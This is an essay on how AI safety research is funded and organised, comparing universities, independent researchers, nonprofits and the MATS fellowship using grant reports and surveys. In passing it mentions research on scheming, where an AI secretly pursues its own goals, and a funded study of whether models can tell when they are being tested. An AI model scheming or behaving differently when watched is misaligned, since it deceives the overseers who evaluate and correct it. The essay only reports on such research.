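Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, argued that safety researchers lose something by working outside academia. A few donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the field, and many of its researchers live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The article warned that too much research focuses on a few ideas, which don't get enough outside scrutiny.

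The article's clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model. Academics in language processing complained that newcomers ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented existing methods. The article also cited a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compared research on scheming with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. It noted that most papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed very powerful AI might be near.

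David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

The article relies mostly on interviews and doesn't measure how much work researchers have duplicated. Still, a grant that pays someone to rediscover a known method has almost no counterfactual value, even if no one else would have funded it. A specialist from the neighbouring academic field would catch some of these cases by reading the proposal.

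Placing the grant in a university may not avoid research fashions, because a few large donors can create them there too. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested in 2024 that some academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisors and funders needed people to give money to. Conventional review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, estimated that review takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, which he considered far too long for work on the newest models.

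### Which projects suit which setting

Universities are well suited to theory that draws on an established discipline. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT have an Alignment Project grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. John Duchi at Stanford leads another funded project on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Few people outside universities have this expertise, and the work can also produce ordinary papers.

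Small experimental teams can also do well there. At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026), three principal investigators have a grant that pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The question is specific enough for a paper, and the grant lasts long enough to hire people.

Work that may go years without a publishable result fits better outside universities. Byrnes thought in 2022 that the independent researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were making more progress on some concrete alignment problems than anyone in academia. That was one participant's opinion, and much of the disagreement is about whether such work counts as progress.

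Nonprofits suit projects that need one team to build one thing. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A professor could split this work among several students, but each would need a result of their own to graduate. Apollo's tests of new models also need a permanent team, because a result that arrives a year late may describe a model nobody uses any more.

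The main divide in access to computing power is between AI companies and everyone else. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and no ordinary grant will cover that for a professor or an independent researcher. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It argued there that its own staff were best placed to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing. It saw no such advantage in many other kinds of research and wanted outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This division suits OpenAI because it leaves the study of its newest models largely to its own employees.

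Experiments on existing models are much cheaper, and a funder can provide the computing to either a university group or an independent researcher. The Alignment Project offered cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Credits are enough for testing how a model behaves. Examining its internal workings requires its weights, the numbers set during training, so a researcher needs an openly released model or special access from a company. An independent researcher with a good contact at an AI company may be better equipped for that work than a professor without one.

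## Judging training, supervision and credibility

A grant can pay for research, train the researcher and make other people more likely to take the work seriously. Universities seem to have an advantage in training and credibility because they offer supervisors and a recognised name. But most of the evidence comes from funders reviewing their own grants and from a training programme surveying its own alumni.

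### One researcher and one lab

In spring 2021 LTFF made 27 grants worth $1.65 million, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives the fund managers' reasons for many of them. John Wentworth, who worked independently, received $35,000. David Krueger, who had just joined the faculty at Cambridge, received up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at a new lab. LTFF expected SFF to support Krueger too, and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of whatever SFF gave. Even if LTFF got nothing back, Krueger's grant would be less than six times the size of Wentworth's.

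Wentworth wanted to build tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that human concepts pick out such natural features of the world that almost any trained model would learn similar concepts. If the hypothesis is true, aligning a model with what people care about may be easier than it looks.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the case for the grant. He found the hypothesis exciting but did not expect the results to change his mind much about how easy alignment will be. He thought Wentworth's record was reason enough to make the grant. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas other people found unexciting. Two other MIRI researchers also thought highly of Wentworth, and four of LTFF's six managers gave the grant the highest possible score.

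Adam Gleave's case for funding Krueger rested mostly on the benefit to students. Many who cared about safety ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave guessed that a student from a safety lab would save six months to a year of reading and thinking after graduation. The lab might also recruit students with no connection to effective altruism and influence more senior researchers, which Gleave considered perhaps the largest benefit and one of the least certain.

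Gleave had doubts too. Krueger could spend the money on a student LTFF would have rejected, although a professor has good reason to choose students carefully. One more lab would also matter less if experienced supervisors became plentiful. Gleave didn't want to fund academic labs indiscriminately, because most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so universities.

Gleave had trained at CHAI, the Berkeley group, and Hubinger worked outside academia, so each was recommending a setting he knew well.

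The Cambridge lab did train people. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov is a doctoral student there under Krueger and another supervisor, and has studied how a language model's internal activity reveals how recently it learned something. Thomas Bush was a research assistant in the lab, then joined a short fellowship called MATS, and is now a doctoral student at Oxford. Either might have entered the field another way, and their work in the lab doesn't show that LTFF's money paid for them.

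It is also hard to credit papers to the grant. The bibliography *David Krueger* lists at least 90 between 2015 and 2025, the earliest of which came out six years before the grant. *What is David Krueger working on?* highlights one on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI agent learned to go to the top right of a maze because the cheese had always been there in training. The first version of that paper appeared in May 2021, within two months of LTFF's payout, so the grant can't have paid for much of it.

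Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal, where he has held a publicly funded research chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. In 2023 he helped to set up the UK AI Security Institute, where he was a research director, and in 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not taking new students. A funder who pays for a new lab in the hope of creating a lasting institution is still relying heavily on one person.

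Wentworth, who also wrote *The Field of AI Alignment*, the essay about streetlighting, was still an independent researcher when SFF supported him in 2025. Other funders evidently stayed interested. But he already had a following in 2021, and $35,000 pays for only a few months of work. Continued funding is also only weak evidence that the research is right, because grantmakers rely partly on each other's opinions.

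When stepping down as LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal named Krueger among several grantees whose grants looked "great" in hindsight (*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 2023). The list also included Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, but not Wentworth. However, it was a short list of examples, and Bergal was judging LTFF's own choices.

### What a supervisor supplies

In December 2020, a few months before those grants, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took questions from the public. One questioner worried that LTFF seldom renewed its grants to independent researchers, who might then go back to safer jobs. Gleave replied that LTFF was happy to renew grants when the work was going well. But he thought it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some other managers worried more about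 bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities.

A supervisor can stop a student from spending a year on an unimportant question. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at LTFF, considered work on unimportant questions the largest danger for long-term independent researchers when he recommended a third grant to Tegan McCaslin, who worked on AI forecasting. Eth thought McCaslin had avoided this danger but would benefit from more feedback. He also thought her work had received less attention than it deserved because no organisation was sharing it, and he suggested that she post more unfinished work where others could comment on it.

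Gleave sometimes recommended independent researchers. In the 2021 round he supported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had a PhD in distributed computing, talked to Hubinger for about an hour a week and hoped to join an organisation later. Some doctoral students get no more than an hour a week with their supervisors. Prior training and regular feedback can therefore replace some of what a supervisor does.

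Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build a community of independent researchers, disagreed with Gleave in the question session. Linsefors argued that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors and less support than independent researchers have now, and called this "proof of concept".

The founders show that people can succeed without a mentor in AI safety, but not that this is common. People who tried and gave up founded no organisations, so they are easy to overlook. Lacking a mentor in AI safety is also different from lacking any research training.

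Linsefors pointed out that a student who works on safety in an ordinary doctoral programme is almost an independent researcher, because the supervisor may know little about the subject. A funder should therefore ask who will read an applicant's drafts, whether the applicant is a student or an independent researcher.

Bergal and Gleave also agreed with Linsefors that AI safety had too few jobs for a rejection to be strong evidence about someone's ability. Gleave was glad to fund people who seemed likely to be good enough for a job within a few years, but he didn't want a large part of the field to work alone permanently.

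### Doctorates and short fellowships

MATS pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, and some of the researchers stay for an extension. A doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States.

In the 2021 round, LTFF gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* puts support per MATS fellow at about $27,000. That figure may be out of date, since the page lists 213 fellows and MATS now reports 446. If both dollar amounts are right, one doctorate costs about as much as nine fellowships. The fellowship costs more per week, at about $2,250 compared with $1,200 for Elders's doctorate if it lasts four years.

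LTFF had a particular problem selecting doctoral students. Strong applicants can usually get money from a government, a university or their supervisor, so those who apply to a small private fund are disproportionately people others have rejected. Elders was an exception because, as a non-British student after Brexit, he was ineligible for most other funding, and he had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge. Gleave expected most doctoral grants to let students start sooner without changing their careers.

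Doctoral students may also settle into a subject outside AI safety. Another of Gleave's grants went to an Oxford student who had published impressive work on causal inference and COVID-19, but nothing aimed directly at AI safety. Gleave estimated about a 25% chance that the student would still not have switched to safety work after three years.

MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 programme, or about one in eighteen (MATS, 2026). By its own count, around 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

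The employment figures in MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 seem even more favourable, but it would be unwise to rely on them. In the breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. Those categories may overlap, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80% for AI safety organisations. Alumni also chose whether to answer, and those with good news were probably more likely to do so.

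The survey's publication figures are easier to believe. About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, and a third had a paper at a top conference.

The two routes overlap considerably. In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were studying for a degree, and Krueger himself mentors for the programme. Some fellows also go on to work independently. In a 2024 MATS survey, which 46% of alumni from its first four programmes answered, 29% of respondents were doing independent alignment research.

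### Selection or training

A programme that takes one applicant in eighteen would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. A funder needs to know how many would have succeeded anyway:

effect of the programme = share of fellows who end up in the field − share who would have ended up there without it

Suppose 80% of fellows become researchers in the field, and 60% would have done so without the fellowship. A hundred fellows then add 20 researchers, and at $27,000 per fellow each additional researcher costs $135,000. If only 30% would have become researchers anyway, the cost falls to $54,000. The 60% and 30% figures are invented, and the true percentage is hard to estimate.

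MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done that winter without the programme, and let them give more than one answer. In response, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% named a job at a technology company that didn't work on alignment. The programme evidently drew some people away from other work, but we can't infer much about its effect on their careers from guesses about one winter.

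The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Credentials and contacts together came up more than twice as often as skill. Those benefits probably help the fellow more than the field, because a better résumé may win the fellow a job that someone equally good would otherwise have had.

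MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Everyone in the comparison had already been good enough to get in, which makes the remaining differences in ability harder to detect, so the results don't show that mentoring matters more than ability. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to give high ratings on all the others.

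The results suggest that grantmakers should not expect to learn too much from an application. Scores on one coding test predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted.

Following the applicants who narrowly missed out would be more informative. MATS put about 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026. Comparing those who never got a place with the last people admitted would come much closer to measuring the programme's effect. Even retention is uncertain. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, lists the share still in the field after one, two and three years as an open question.

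Judging doctorates requires the same kind of comparison. Hubinger named four good alignment researchers who had come out of CHAI, including Gleave. They might have done well anywhere, and a list of successes leaves out the students who did something else.

### Reviews of past grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) graded 23 grants, worth about $804,000, from two of the fund's rounds at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then compared the findings with what the fund could have expected. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

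| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. The share would be 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes went well. Sempere followed up on some grantees who had little online and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better, which supports Hubinger's emphasis on Wentworth's record.

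Sempere did not report results separately for universities and independent researchers. Others can't easily do so, because most of the individual assessments are private to spare the grantees embarrassment. The two published assessments cover a YouTube channel about alignment and a community centre in Moscow. Grading against expectations also makes comparison difficult, because a modest project that went to plan scores higher than an ambitious one that fell a little short.

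Open Philanthropy did a much deeper assessment of MIRI's theoretical research in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though the outside academics did not see the newest result, which was still confidential. One Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

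The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

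This is a point in favour of supervision, but the advisers were judging a hypothetical student. MIRI was a nonprofit with several researchers, and no university group went through the same review. The assessment also can't separate the effect of MIRI's setting from that of its unusual subject, since professors working on the same problems might have made equally slow progress. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work.

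A funder's good record may not carry over to its next team. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the charity evaluated LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but has not extended that judgement to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers.

### Who takes the work seriously

The confidential result in the 2016 assessment was about logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of that result. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers were, on balance, still sceptical of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large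 grant would look like a special endorsement.

This is unusually direct evidence that academic credibility can influence funding decisions. But the credibility was the reviewer's, and MIRI's own researchers still worked outside universities. A funder who is unsure about an independent researcher could pay a respected academic to review the work, which costs far less than setting up a university post.

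There is less evidence that a university post makes policymakers listen. When LTFF gave the Legal Priorities Project $135,000 for academic legal research, Eth expected policymakers and legal scholars to pay more attention to people with prestigious credentials. This is plausible, but it was only Eth's impression. Krueger initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Being a Cambridge professor may have helped, but Krueger's contacts and persistence may have mattered just as much.

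Researchers can get through peer review without a university post. After the programme's spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 75% of the fellows had published results in some form, and that 57% of those had work accepted at a conference. MATS also counts more than 7,400 citations to its fellows' papers. However, many of its mentors work at well-known AI companies, and their names may attract readers as a university's would.

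Among private funders, personal contacts can matter more than a university post or a publication. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's post, complained that managers had so little time that they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, and that applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. A professor unknown to the fund could therefore be at a disadvantage against an independent researcher with contacts there. A funder could check for this by removing names and affiliations from some applications and comparing the scores.
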